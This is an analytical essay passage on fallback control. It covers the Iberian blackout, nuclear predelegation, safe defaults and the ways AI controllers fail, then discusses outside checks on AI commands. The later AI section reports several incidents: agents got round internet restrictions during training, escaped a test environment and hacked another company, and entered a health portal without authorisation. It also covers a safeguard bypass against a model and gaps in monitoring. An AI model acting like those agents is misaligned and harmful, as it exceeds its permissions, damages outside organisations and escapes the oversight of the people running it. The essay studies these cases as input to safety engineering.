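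Many Spanish wind and solar plants absorbed reactive power in a fixed ratio to their output, whatever the voltage. From 12:32 their output fell by about 500 megawatts in 48 seconds. Albustami and Taha (2025) calculate in *The Iberian Blackout* that, at a typical ratio, this drop would have reduced absorption by about 100 megavars (the unit for reactive power). Rooftop solar systems were also disconnecting themselves as the voltage rose.

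At 12:32:57 a relay near Granada disconnected a transformer, cutting off 355 megawatts of generation that had been absorbing 165 megavars of reactive power. The voltage rose again. Nineteen seconds later another 727 megawatts disconnected near Badajoz, then almost immediately 928 megawatts across five provinces. Each relay protected the equipment behind it but removed absorption that the rest of the grid needed, which brought the voltage closer to the limits at which neighbouring relays would trip.

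pv magazine's *Entso-E report finds systemic failures behind 2025 Iberian blackout* (2026) reports that a significant number of plants disconnected before the voltage reached the threshold specified for their connection, and POWER adds that some did so without the delay that would have let a brief spike pass. At Granada, the 400-kilovolt grid was at 417.9 kilovolts just before the trip, below the 435 that Spain allowed. But relays often measure the voltage inside a plant, on the other side of a transformer, where it can be higher. The panel could not explain some of the disconnections because records were missing, so the share caused by wrong settings is unknown.

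The last local defence was load shedding. By 12:33:19 the peninsula was losing synchronism with the rest of Europe and its frequency was dropping. The frequency fell to 48 Hz, according to Carbon Brief, and relays disconnected customers and the pumps of hydroelectric stations. The panel found that the relays worked as required. However, they were designed for a shortage of generation, and disconnecting customers also unloads the lines. Spain's energy ministry said in 2025 that load shedding may therefore have added to the rise in voltage, as PV Tech's *Investigation finds renewables not responsible for Spain’s April blackout* reports. This is physically plausible, and the panel's diagram of causes includes a further loss of reactive absorption by loads. But the peninsula was already losing synchronism when load shedding began, so the shedding cannot have started the collapse.

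One set of local actions clearly helped. At 12:33:21, relays cut the alternating-current lines to France because the two sides were out of step. The line to Morocco had already disconnected. The rest of Europe kept its power, apart from a small area of France near the border.

Separate local actions made the collapse worse, and the plants' overvoltage relays contributed the most. Stronger central control would not have solved the problem by itself. Spain had shunt reactors that could absorb more reactive power, but about 42 per cent of their capacity was disconnected and operators had to switch it by hand. Albustami and Taha cite the panel's finding that manual control was too slow for the final 38 seconds. Only equipment that adjusted its reactive power automatically could have held the voltage down in that time. The episode was too brief to count as a voltage violation on the industry's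 incident scale. The scale requires more than 30 seconds of high voltage, and Spain had 16, according to a passage of the panel's report reproduced in *INFORME FINAL SOBRE EL APAGÓN DEL 28-04-2025 EN ESPAÑA Y PORTUGAL (ENTSO-E)* (2026).

The system needed a better local rule. Wind and solar plants can absorb more reactive power when the voltage rises, just as governors add power when the frequency falls, but Spain did not require them to. According to UKERC, the grid operator had identified this gap and was waiting for the regulator to approve a change. The panel now recommends that these plants actively control voltage and that load shedding take account of fast changes in voltage.

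Operators could also use a monitor like the one in runtime assurance. Albustami and Taha propose a program that checks whether the next disconnection would push nearby relays past their limits before automatic controls could respond. If so, it searches for the cheapest fast action that would prevent this. In simulations, including one of a 2,000-node network that reproduced the Iberian mechanism, it flagged every event that set off further disconnections within the relays' response time. The method can allow for missing data by assuming a range of relay settings, but it can classify fewer states as safe as that range widens. Spain's operators would have needed a wide range because many real settings did not match the requirements.

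### Which functions to keep

When a system cannot maintain all its functions, it should first keep those that prevent irreversible harm, then those that preserve the ability to restart, and only then the service itself. Load shedding follows this order by cutting power to some customers so that the generators, which everyone will need afterwards, stay connected. An overvoltage relay with the right settings also follows it, because a station that disconnects can return within hours, while one with damaged equipment may take months. If the relay is set too low, it interrupts service when the equipment is not at risk.

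Preserving the ability to restart takes priority over maintaining service, because without it a short interruption becomes a long one. When the frequency of Britain's electricity grid fell in August 2019, some commuter trains around London shut themselves down. Stopping kept the passengers safe, but about 30 trains could not move again until a technician arrived with a laptop, and the disruption lasted long after the electricity had returned.

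Spain also had trouble restarting its grid. Restoring a dead grid requires *black start*, in which a few power stations start without outside electricity and then supply the others. POWER reports that attempts failed in several regions, including Galicia, Cantabria and Andalusia, and engineers had to bring in power from neighbouring zones. Telephone systems at some generators and local network companies also failed. France and Morocco were able to supply electricity for the restart because relays at the borders had kept their grids out of the collapse. Spain's transmission grid was fully restored at about 4:00 the next morning. In October 2026 the country's competition regulator warned that the restoration process had never been fully tested (González, 2026, *Spain's competition regulator denounces Red Eléctrica for coordination failures*).

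The order applies only to functions that the remaining equipment can perform properly. Stall protection prevents irreversible harm, but Airbus is right to remove it when sensor readings are unreliable, as the Qantas flight shows. In such cases the designer needs another way to do the same job, such as an independent sensor or better crew training.

A function can also rise in priority as time passes. For most households, an hour without electricity is lost service. For someone who relies on a ventilator at home, the outage becomes life-threatening when the battery runs out. Telephone masts and substations also have batteries that run down. A plan for degraded operation therefore needs to state how long each function can be absent, as well as its priority.

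## Who may act when the centre is silent?

A fallback needs both the ability to act and permission to act. A missile crew with working missiles and no order has only the ability. A crew that must wait for an order is useless once everyone who could give one is dead, but a crew that may fire without one could start a war because a cable has broken. SAGE's planners met this problem at the last level of their fallback plan, where interceptor squadrons fought alone. The problem was most dangerous in the command of long-range nuclear weapons.

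### Always and never

Leaders want nuclear weapons always to be usable on their order, even after a surprise attack, and never to be used by accident or without authority. The political scientist Peter Feaver called this the "always/never" problem. A lock that needs a code from the president helps with "never", but it makes the weapons unusable if the president is dead and nobody else has the code. Feaver and Geers, in *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit*, add a third demand: civilians should control nuclear weapons more tightly than any other weapons.

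Feaver contrasted two kinds of control. Under *assertive* control, political leaders keep the codes or the warheads out of commanders' hands until the leaders decide to use the weapons. Under *delegative* control, commanders hold usable weapons and leaders rely on them to obey. Narang, in *A New Framework for Thinking about Regional NC3*, objects that control varies along a scale between the two. A government may keep tight control in peacetime and loosen it as a crisis worsens, or treat one part of its force differently from another. He argues that every nuclear state at some point gives commanders the ability to use the weapons, whether or not it also gives them the authority.

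### What Eisenhower allowed in advance

In the mid-1950s, President Dwight Eisenhower first gave commanders advance authority to use nuclear weapons that defended American airspace. He authorised broader instructions in May 1957 and approved them in late 1959, according to the National Security Archive's *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998). Burr (2001), who published the text of the instructions, says the recipients included the heads of the European and Atlantic commands and of Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the long-range bombers and missiles.

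These commanders could use nuclear weapons without an order if there was no time or no way to reach the president. The instructions covered a nuclear attack on the United States, a missile launched at it from a submarine, and a major assault on large American forces abroad. The instructions did not require an assault abroad to be nuclear so, as Burr points out, the commander in Europe could have used nuclear weapons first if a conventional attack was overwhelming his troops.

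Eisenhower tightened the drafts several times. In June 1958 he objected that delegating to a "local commander would be getting pretty far out". He wanted only six or seven commanders to read the instructions, and each had to certify that he had shown them to nobody else. The authority lasted only until a commander could reach the president or a successor. Besides silence, the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC* required a nuclear attack to have occurred, confirmed by procedures the president had approved. The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic* instructed that commander to warn his bomber crews that he might recall them before they reached their targets.

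Feaver and Geers make a good case for this arrangement. It costs almost nothing, whereas hardening communications against every possible attack would be ruinously expensive. It also keeps the decision with the president, who can set the conditions as narrowly as he likes. The alternatives are worse. The legal line of succession runs through officials who mostly know little about war plans. Passing command automatically down the military ranks could create what Feaver and Geers call "multiple presidents", a split brain in nuclear command, if links to senior officials kept failing and recovering.

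One argument against advance authority is that it rules out any lock that depends on a code only the president holds, because the authority has to work when nobody can reach him. A commander must have everything needed to give a valid order, so he can also give an unauthorised order that looks valid to everyone below him. Safety then depends on his judgement. In 1957 General Curtis LeMay, SAC's long-serving commander, told a presidential commission that he would strike first if he saw Soviet aircraft massing for an attack. The released text of Eisenhower's instructions does not permit that.

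Feaver and Geers find advance authority easier to justify for air defence weapons than for bombers and long-range missiles. Interceptors are useful for only a few minutes, and their warheads would explode mainly over the United States and Canada, so a mistake would be less likely to start a war.

It is unclear how long the arrangement lasted. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Ike Delegated Approval for Nuclear Strike, Files Show*, the documents suggest that Presidents Kennedy and Johnson continued it. In October 1968 Johnson's advisers were still trying to narrow a plan for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China if the president was dead or missing. The government reportedly planned to revoke at least some of the authority in 1976. Whether any of it remains is secret, as are parts of the 1959 instructions.

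### A general in the air

SAC also needed a headquarters that could survive an attack. In March 1962 it proposed a command centre 3,500 feet underground, meant to withstand direct hits by 100-megaton weapons. According to an Air Force history published by the U.S. Department of Defense, the service's senior council doubted that the centre could survive future weapons and questioned whether the country's response should depend on one fortified place. SAC's commander, General Thomas Power, said he preferred long-endurance aircraft to a centre far from his headquarters. The department stopped the project in 1963.

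From 3 February 1961 to 24 July 1990, the US Strategic Air Command always had at least one command aircraft in the air with a general and his staff on board. Its call sign was "Looking Glass" because it mirrored the underground command post. According to *The Airborne Command Post System* (Boensch, 2024), from 1967 such aircraft could also launch Minuteman missiles by radio. But in peacetime the aircrews had no access to armed missiles. The equipment let them take over only if the ground crews had been destroyed or had given them access.

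Accounts differ on what the general was allowed to do. The Saturday Evening Post's *The Doomsday Plane* (2021) reports that he originally had legal authority to order nuclear strikes if command on the ground was lost. U.S. Strategic Command, which replaced SAC, describes the aircraft as a guarantee that the forces would act only as the president dictated. Both could be true if the general was carrying out a president's advance instructions. But Eisenhower wanted to limit those instructions to a few top commanders, and the released documents do not show whether the head of SAC could pass his authority to a general on the aircraft.

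### Perimeter

The Soviet Union more formally separated the ability to launch from permission to launch. *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025) describes a command system that could not physically transmit a launch order in peacetime. If the warning system reported an attack, the duty officer would set up a conference call that probably had to include the country's leader, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff. They could agree to send a *preliminary command*, which connected the launch system but launched nothing. The General Staff would then wait for confirmation of the attack, normally nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, before the leaders decided whether to retaliate.

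The preliminary command also gave a reserve command post permission to launch if its staff established that nuclear weapons had exploded and that both the leadership and the General Staff's central command post were gone. They could then use Perimeter, a set of rockets that would fly over the country and transmit launch orders directly to the missile silos. Leaders who received a doubtful warning could therefore send the preliminary command and wait, rather than launch immediately or risk dying before they could respond.

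Accounts differ on whether Perimeter needed people to launch. According to The Independent, Bruce Blair, a former American launch officer, claimed in 1993 that sensors could fire the command rockets automatically, which other specialists considered unlikely but not impossible. IEEE Spectrum's *Russia's Doomsday Device Supposedly Still Active and Being Upgraded* describes the machine as passing launch authority to whoever was on duty in a bunker, who might be a junior officer.

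Soviet officials disagree about whether an automatic trigger was ever deployed. In *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995), General Varfolomei Korobushin said that an automatic system was in place, though switched off except in a crisis, and that nobody would have to push a button. Viktor Surikov, a missile engineer, told Hines and colleagues that he and his staff had designed the trigger but that the chief of the General Staff had rejected it on Korobushin's advice. General Andrian Danilevich said that the Soviets had stopped developing such systems because they were too dangerous and unreliable, but several other interviewees said the trigger had been deployed. *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009) summarises the disagreement.

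Surikov's account is more convincing, since a designer has little reason to invent the rejection of his own work. Podvig also cites Soviet documents showing that the automatic mode lacked support among the leaders and never operated. A person therefore probably had to decide, but it is unknown how much freedom the reserve post's staff had.

### When silence means a broken line

Both countries required evidence of an attack as well as silence, and a rough calculation shows why. Suppose a vital link fails by accident once a year and has a 1 per cent chance each year of being cut by a real attack. About 99 silences in 100 would then be accidents. Now suppose the commander also needs a second sign, such as a sensor reporting an explosion, and that sign appears falsely in one accidental silence in 10,000. About 99 per cent of the cases that meet both conditions would then be real attacks.

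But the second sign helps this much only if it is independent of the first. On 24 November 1961 SAC lost contact with NORAD and with the missile warning radar at Thule in Greenland at the same moment. The lines were supposed to be separate, so an attack seemed a plausible explanation, and SAC prepared its bombers to take off. A B-52 crew near Thule reported that the base was still there. The lines all ran through one relay station in Colorado, where a motor had overheated.

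The US Strategic Air Command (SAC) kept a B-52 circling near Thule to check whether the early-warning radar there was still standing if contact with it was lost. In January 1968 the B-52 on duty caught fire and crashed a few miles from the base with four hydrogen bombs on board. Scott Sagan's *The Limits of Safety* (1993) argues that if a bomb had exploded and destroyed the radar, SAC would have lost contact with both the radar and the aircraft, and might have concluded that an attack had begun.

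### Central rules or local judgement?

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that for some systems there is no good answer to who should decide. He classified systems by two properties. In a *complex* system, small failures can combine in ways that nobody foresaw and that operators cannot see at first. In a *tightly coupled* system, each step quickly leads to the next, with little time or slack for stopping. Complex systems, such as universities, need local control because the people nearest the trouble must be free to investigate and improvise. Tightly coupled systems, such as dams, need central control because there is time only for prescribed responses that everyone follows exactly. A nuclear power station is both complex and tightly coupled, so it needs both kinds of control. Perrow thought that no organisation could provide both and that the most dangerous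 systems of this kind should close.

His main example is the accident at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, in March 1979. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape from the reactor. A light in the control room showed only that the equipment had sent the signal to close the valve, but the operators took it to mean that the valve was shut. Emergency pumps started automatically. The operators then saw the water level rising in a vessel they had been trained never to let fill, so they reduced the flow from the pumps. The reactor core partly melted.

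Researchers in California replied that some organisations, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control, do combine the two kinds of control. *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (1987), by Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, describes American aircraft carriers, which have a strict chain of command but let even the most junior sailor on deck halt flying on seeing a danger, without asking anyone. The psychologist Karl Weick explained in the same year that an organisation can let people decide separately if it first trains them all in the same assumptions and priorities, because they will then tend to decide alike.

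Three Mile Island doesn't fully fit either Perrow's argument or the high-reliability researchers'. The operators made a local decision under a centrally taught rule, as the high-reliability researchers recommend, but the rule was wrong for that accident. The valve leaked for more than two hours before someone closed another valve behind it, so time was not as short as Perrow's argument requires. An indicator of the valve's real position might have been enough for the operators to respond correctly.

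The evidence from aircraft carriers supports a narrower claim than the high-reliability researchers make. When a sailor stops a landing by mistake, the pilot flies another circuit, and the ship can send up a tanker aircraft if fuel runs low. This slack makes the system less tightly coupled than it looks. Crews also practise the same operations thousands of times. Nuclear commanders with advance authority had neither advantage, because they were permitted to start something irreversible in conditions nobody had experienced.

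Sagan tested both theories on American nuclear forces and found more support for Perrow. On 25 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at the SAGE direction centre in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and set off a sabotage alarm. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, faulty wiring instead triggered the signal for nuclear-armed interceptors to take off. An officer learned of the mistake and drove onto the runway, flashing his lights, to stop them. This combination of a mistaken sighting and faulty wiring is what Perrow predicted, although local initiative stopped the aircraft.

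The fact that no accidental nuclear war has happened is weak evidence for the high-reliability view. If the risk had been 6 per cent a year, there would still have been about a 6 per cent chance of going 45 years without one.

### Limiting what a local commander may do

The carrier example suggests giving people near the danger wide permission to stop and much narrower permission to start. Designers can narrow it in several ways:

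| Limit | Example | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Place | Each centre defends only its own area | A raid crosses the boundary |
| Kind of action | A sailor may halt flying but not order a launch | The emergency needs a forbidden action |
| Amount | Each isolated controller may use 15 megawatts | The allowance is too small for the need |
| Time | Permission lasts 30 minutes | The silence lasts longer |
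| Approval | Two officers must agree | One is out of reach, or both believe the same false report |

Authority can expire when contact returns, as Eisenhower's did, or at a fixed time, as a computer's lease does. Expiry on contact depends on the holder, who may not notice that contact has returned or may not want to acknowledge it. Feaver and Geers expect control to be hard to return in a fast-moving crisis. A fixed time avoids that problem but can leave nobody with permission to act during a long silence. For irreversible actions, that is usually better than letting authority last too long.

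Two-party approval reduces wrong actions but makes necessary ones harder. Suppose each officer is reachable 90 per cent of the time in an emergency and, when consulted during a false alarm, wrongly approves 1 per cent of the time:

| Rule | Enough officers reachable | Wrong approval with all consulted |
|---|---|---|
| One officer decides | 90% | 1% |
| Two out of two must agree | 81% | 0.01% |
| Two out of three must agree | 97% | 0.03% |
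| Any one of three may decide | 99.9% | 3% |

Requiring approval from two out of three officers does better than relying on one officer on both counts. But the figures hold only if the officers' errors are independent, and three officers looking at the same false radar picture may all approve. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2019) notes that two-person rules are common throughout the nuclear chain of command, while several states leave the legal authority to order an attack with one person. In those states the rule protects against a rogue officer but not against a rogue or mistaken leader.

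### Stop, hold or continue

If nobody has permission to decide, the equipment follows its safe default. For a train that loses contact with its controllers, the obvious default is to stop. Railway brakes have long worked this way, applying automatically if they lose the air pressure that holds them off.

Even so, stopping can kill people. Japanese National Railways once required crews to stop a burning train immediately. In 1969, the crew of an express on fire in the nearly 14-kilometre Hokuriku Tunnel drove out before fighting the fire. Nobody died, but the railway disciplined the crew for breaking the rule. In 1972, another crew followed the rule and stopped in the same tunnel, and 30 people died. The railway then changed the rule to require burning trains to leave a tunnel before stopping.

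An aircraft cannot stop, and it can circle only until its fuel runs low. Under American rules, a pilot who loses radio contact in cloud must continue along the last assigned route at a height set by a formula. This is safe largely because controllers also know the rule and can keep other aircraft away. Drones are usually programmed to fly back to base, but the program can fail. In August 2010 a US Navy helicopter drone lost its link over Maryland and, because of a software fault, flew into restricted airspace near Washington instead of returning.

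A ventilator that loses contact with a hospital's central monitoring system should continue with its last settings, because a patient who cannot breathe unaided may die within minutes if it stops. Those settings are not safe indefinitely, because the right ones change with the patient's condition. If the ventilator itself fails, many models open a valve to the room's air and sound an alarm. The valve helps a patient who can still breathe, but a paralysed patient needs a nurse with a hand-operated bag.

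The right default can also change during a single silence. A drone might continue for one minute in case the link returns, circle for ten, and then fly home while it still has enough fuel.

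## How does an AI controller fail or become unavailable?

An AI controller can stop responding because a computer breaks, because too many requests arrive at once, or because its supplier or a government switches the model off. It can also keep sending commands that are slightly worse than before, or plainly harmful. These five events differ in how and how soon people notice them, and in how many sites they affect at once.

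| Event | Usual first sign | Time to notice | Sites affected together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outage of the model or its network | Requests fail | Seconds to minutes | Every site that uses the affected service or region |
| Overload | Slow or refused answers | Minutes | Every site that shares the capacity |
| Withdrawal | A notice, or a sudden refusal | At once | Every customer the decision covers |
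| Silent loss of quality | Complaints, or worse results | Days to weeks | Often a scattered minority |
| Harmful or unauthorised commands | An alarm from a separate check, or damage | Minutes to weeks | One site, or all that meet the same conditions |

Most of the documented cases from 2025 and 2026 involve general services such as ChatGPT rather than AI that runs critical equipment. But many organisations rent a model instead of running their own, so an operator whose controller depended on one of these services could have had the same problems at the same time.

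### Outages

Late on 9 June 2025 OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, had an outage that lasted more than 15 hours. OpenAI traced it to a routine daily update of the operating system on its servers. The update restarted a program that manages network connections. That program then conflicted with another networking program and deleted the servers' routes to the rest of the network. Alarms went off immediately, but the engineers had no emergency tool for restoring the connections and had to reinstall software on the affected machines. At the worst point about 35 per cent of ChatGPT requests failed, as did about 25 per cent of requests through the API, which other companies' programs use to reach the models.

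A controller can keep working through a partial outage by retrying failed requests. If a quarter of requests fail at random, a controller that tries each request up to four times gets no answer only about once in 256 requests. However, the retries add about a third to the traffic while the supplier has fewer servers to handle it.

Short outages can be more complete. OpenAI's *Increased errors in the API* (2025) describes how one wrong routing rule made most requests to a widely used part of the API fail for 13 minutes. OpenAI (2026) reports that an incompatible configuration update disrupted ChatGPT, the API and the company's programming assistant, Codex, on 25 July 2026. An operator that used one of these products as the backup for another would have had trouble with both.

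A company the operator has no contract with can also cause an outage. On 23 July 2026 a firm that supplies OpenAI's infrastructure accidentally extended routine maintenance to equipment carrying traffic in and out of one region. OpenAI (2026) reports that its engineers began moving traffic elsewhere after about 65 minutes and that the disruption lasted 6 hours and 42 minutes.

### Overload and the stalled taxis

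On 2 June 2026, a new configuration made one of OpenAI's internal services keep opening new connections to a shared system. This used up capacity and caused errors and delays for over two hours. The program that limits each customer's requests was failing, so Codex refused requests and wrongly told users they had exceeded their limits, according to OpenAI (2026). An operator who believed that message would have looked for a fault in their own system.

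Human attention can also be the capacity that runs short. On 20 December 2025 a power cut put out traffic lights across San Francisco and at one point left 130,000 customers without electricity. Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) describes driverless taxis run by Alphabet's Waymo freezing mid-ride. Videos showed several standing in the street with their hazard lights flashing.

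Waymo's software treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns, but a car sometimes requests confirmation before it goes. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but that the power cut produced a "concentrated spike" in these requests. A backlog formed, and the delayed answers added to the congestion. As the power cut continued, Waymo paused the service, directed the cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to their depots in waves.

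Waymo's account does not give the number of requests or the length of the delays, but an example with invented figures shows how quickly such a queue can grow. Suppose a remote team can answer 40 requests a minute and normally receives 30. If a power cut raises requests to 100 a minute for ten minutes, 600 pile up, and the last car in the queue waits 15 minutes. After the rate returns to 30, the team needs an hour to clear the backlog.

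A queue like this is easy to measure, so staff can spot the overload within minutes. Preventing it is harder because one power cut affects every car in the area at once, and a team sized for ordinary days has no spare capacity. The stalled cars also got in each other's way. Stanford University's Center for Internet and Society pointed out that staff might have to move particular cars before others could leave, which is difficult if remote assistance handles each car separately.

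Waymo introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when its service was new. Its remedy was to send every car information about power cuts so that it can cross dark junctions more decisively. That should shorten the queue, but it also removes some human checks. Whether the change makes the cars safer depends on how often staff had prevented a mistake, which Waymo does not report. The cars also needed a better safe default. Pulling over before asking for help would block less traffic than waiting in the road.

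### Withdrawal

The AI company Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, along with Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for selected organisations. Three days later, the US government ordered the company to stop all foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) announced that the company had to disable both models for all customers. Its other models stayed available.

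The order covered only foreigners, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality as requests came in. The government had acted on a report that Amazon researchers could bypass Fable 5's safeguards and make it find software vulnerabilities. Anthropic argued that weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, but it complied. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the controls were lifted on 30 June and that general access returned on 1 July, 19 days after the order.

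Customers would have noticed this withdrawal immediately, because Fable 5 stopped being available. No engineer could have fixed it, and nobody could have predicted how long it would last. Even an operator with its own generators, spare servers and a second network connection would have lost access at the same time as everyone else.

It is less clear whether OpenAI's pause in September 2026 affected any customers. One of its agents (models that use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks) had got around restrictions on internet access during training. In a statement quoted in Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, OpenAI said it was pausing all other training, evaluation and "inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models. The pause would last until the company had confirmed the gap was closed and tested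 the system further.

Inference means running a model to produce answers or actions, so the wording could include agents that customers were using. But OpenAI's description of the pause does not mention customers or establish that any lost access. The company had earlier paused some training in August, after its models escaped a test environment and hacked another AI company, Hugging Face. Work on products for customers continued during that pause, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

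A customer can also end the arrangement. In early 2026 Anthropic wanted to keep limits on using its Claude models for surveillance and autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon insisted on being free to use them for every lawful purpose. In March the Pentagon formally labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk. Fortune's *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports that President Trump gave the military six months to phase out Claude.

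The order required working systems to change models, but the early reports do not show that any had done so. In a Reuters report carried by Air Force Times, sources said the military was still using Claude after the ban. Joe Saunders, who runs the government contractor RunSafe Security, estimated in the same report that certifying a replacement for an existing system could take 12 to 18 months. At that rate, a system could be without a certified model for six months to a year after the deadline. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* estimates that swapping one model for another on a classified network would take minutes, but that retraining the staff would take much longer.

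### Silent loss of quality

On 5 August 2025 Anthropic's systems began mistakenly sending some requests for its Sonnet 4 model to servers set up for much longer inputs. Answers still arrived, but some were worse. The error affected 0.8 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests at first. A routine change in how Anthropic spread its traffic then made the error more common, and it affected 16 per cent of requests in the worst hour, on 31 August. Anthropic began releasing a fix on 4 September.

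Two other faults overlapped with it. One occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, and the other could make a model discard the most probable next word. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) explains why the company's engineers took so long to find them. Their tests missed the faults, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules limited which conversations they could read. The symptoms also varied between platforms, so users' complaints did not point to one cause.

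A heartbeat doesn't detect faults like these, or harmful commands, because the model keeps answering. Operators can catch more of these faults by regularly sending questions whose correct answers they know, but a small number of tests will probably miss a rare fault. If the fault affects 0.8 per cent of requests at random, an operator needs about 370 test questions for a 95 per cent chance that at least one reaches a faulty server. At 16 per cent, 18 questions are enough. The test reveals the fault only if the faulty server's answer is recognisably wrong.

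Anthropic's routing made this kind of testing less reliable because it tended to send follow-up requests to the server that had handled the first one. A site could therefore get poor answers repeatedly while a neighbouring site had no trouble, and 370 questions in one conversation might all go to one healthy server. Test questions should come from many separate sessions, and operators with several sites should compare results across them.

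Quality fell again in the spring of 2026, this time because of changes to Anthropic's products, including the programming tool Claude Code. On 4 March the company reduced how much reasoning the tool did by default, to make it faster, and reversed this 34 days later after complaints. On 26 March it introduced a bug that kept deleting the model's record of its earlier reasoning, which made the model forgetful and repetitive. The bug passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test, and took 15 days to fix.

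The last change, on 16 April, was an instruction to keep answers short. Weeks of testing had found no harm, but broader tests later showed a 3 per cent drop in performance, and Anthropic removed the instruction after four days. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, programs that called the models directly through the API were unaffected.

A drop of that size is hard to distinguish from chance. Suppose a controller that normally gets 90 per cent of its test tasks right drops to 87 per cent. On 100 tasks, luck alone typically moves the score by about three points in either direction. The operator needs nearly 700 tasks to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the drop with a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent.

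### Commands outside the system's authority

According to Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*, a Romanian news report, OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert in the September incident about 15 minutes after the agent reached an outside chatbot, and a human reviewer began to examine it three minutes later. But the training run continued for about two and a half hours more. Staff had expected it to stop automatically, and when it didn't, they were unsure whether it should have stopped.

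A default rule for uncertain cases can shorten that delay. In describing its monitoring, OpenAI says it expects staff to pause an activity unless they can show conclusively within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Half an hour may be acceptable for a training run, but it would be much too long for a controller directing aircraft. There, the system would have to block the command before people investigate.

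Other cases took far longer to find. On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent looking for figures on public spending on medicines gained unauthorised access to an Australian health services portal and opened some private files. OpenAI noticed 54 days later, while reviewing its models' past activity. The Australian authorities said the agent had not reached any individual's personal data. OpenAI has since notified dozens of organisations about agents that bypassed security controls or had other unwanted effects on their systems.

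A situation that leads an AI controller to give a harmful command at one site may do the same at every site that uses the same model, even though each agent may affect only one organisation at a time. Similarly, one flight plan stopped both of NATS's computers in 2023.

Testing before deployment does not remove the problem either. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a model built for long tasks exposed failures that earlier tests had missed. The company suspended access and added monitoring of whole sequences of actions. This matters because steps that are acceptable individually can cause harm together. For example, an AI controller on a power grid may have permission to disconnect any one line for maintenance, but disconnecting three in a row could cut off a town.

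### Three outside checks

A separate device or program can check an AI controller's commands before they take effect, or check the results afterwards. Suppose an AI controller runs the pump that fills a town's water tank. The tank has a floor area of 100 square metres and overflows at a depth of 5 metres. The town uses 4 cubic metres a minute.

The simplest check is a hard limit. A device between the controller and the pump rejects any command to pump more than 8 cubic metres a minute, because a faster flow could burst a pipe. As with the monitor in runtime assurance, engineers can test this device thoroughly without understanding the AI controller. It raises a false alarm when exceeding the limit would be right, for example during a large fire, when the town may need the water more than an intact pipe. It misses commands that are harmful only in certain circumstances, such as pumping 8 cubic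 metres a minute into a nearly full tank.

The second check uses a simple model of the process to predict what a command will do:

predicted depth = current depth + (inflow − outflow) × minutes ÷ 100

At 8 cubic metres a minute, the water rises by 4 centimetres a minute. Suppose the check blocks any command that would take the depth above 4.8 metres within ten minutes. It allows full pumping at 4 metres, where the predicted depth is 4.4 metres, and blocks it at 4.5 metres, where the predicted depth is 4.9 metres.

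This check fails if its model or its readings are wrong. If the depth gauge sticks at 4 metres, the prediction stays at 4.4 and the tank overflows after 25 minutes. A separate gauge for the check would remove that weakness. False alarms occur when the AI controller has better information than the simple model. For example, the controller might be filling the tank because firefighters are about to draw extra water, while the check assumes normal use. A tight check therefore cancels some good decisions as well as bad ones.

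The third check compares the result with the prediction. After one minute of full pumping, the gauge should have risen by 4 centimetres. If it hasn't moved, the gauge or the pump is faulty, or the prediction is wrong. The operator has to choose how large a difference should trigger an alarm. Suppose that in normal operation the differences follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 centimetre, and the check runs every minute. An alarm set at 3 centimetres would go off falsely about four times a day. Raising the threshold to 4 centimetres would cut this to about once every 11 days but would let smaller errors through. Keeping it at 3 centimetres but requiring two differences in a row to exceed it would cause a false alarm about once every three months, if the errors are independent, and would delay detection by only a minute.

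Monitoring an AI controller by its results misses any harm that nobody measures. If the controller switched to a polluted well, the water level would still look normal. OpenAI made this kind of error with some of its alerts. When an agent did not get the information it was looking for, the company's monitoring sometimes took this as evidence that the agent had failed to reach an outside service, although its requests had gone out. Results also arrive too late for some actions. Staff have time to turn off a pump if the tank takes 25 minutes to overflow, but not to stop a missile that the controller has already launched.

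Harmful commands are usually rare, so even an accurate check produces mostly false alarms. Suppose one command in 10,000 is harmful, and a check blocks 99 per cent of harmful commands and 1 per cent of harmless ones. Out of a million commands, it would block 99 of the 100 harmful ones and about 10,000 harmless ones. Staff who investigated every alarm would find a real problem in about one of every hundred, and might stop looking carefully.

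Anthropic accepted more false alarms when it restored Fable 5. Its new filter blocks the bypass described by Amazon's researchers more than 99 per cent of the time, but also blocks more harmless programming requests. Blocked requests go to an older model, Opus 4.8, so most users affected by a false alarm should still get an answer. A false alarm in a water system would also do little harm if a basic float switch could run the pump until someone had looked into it.

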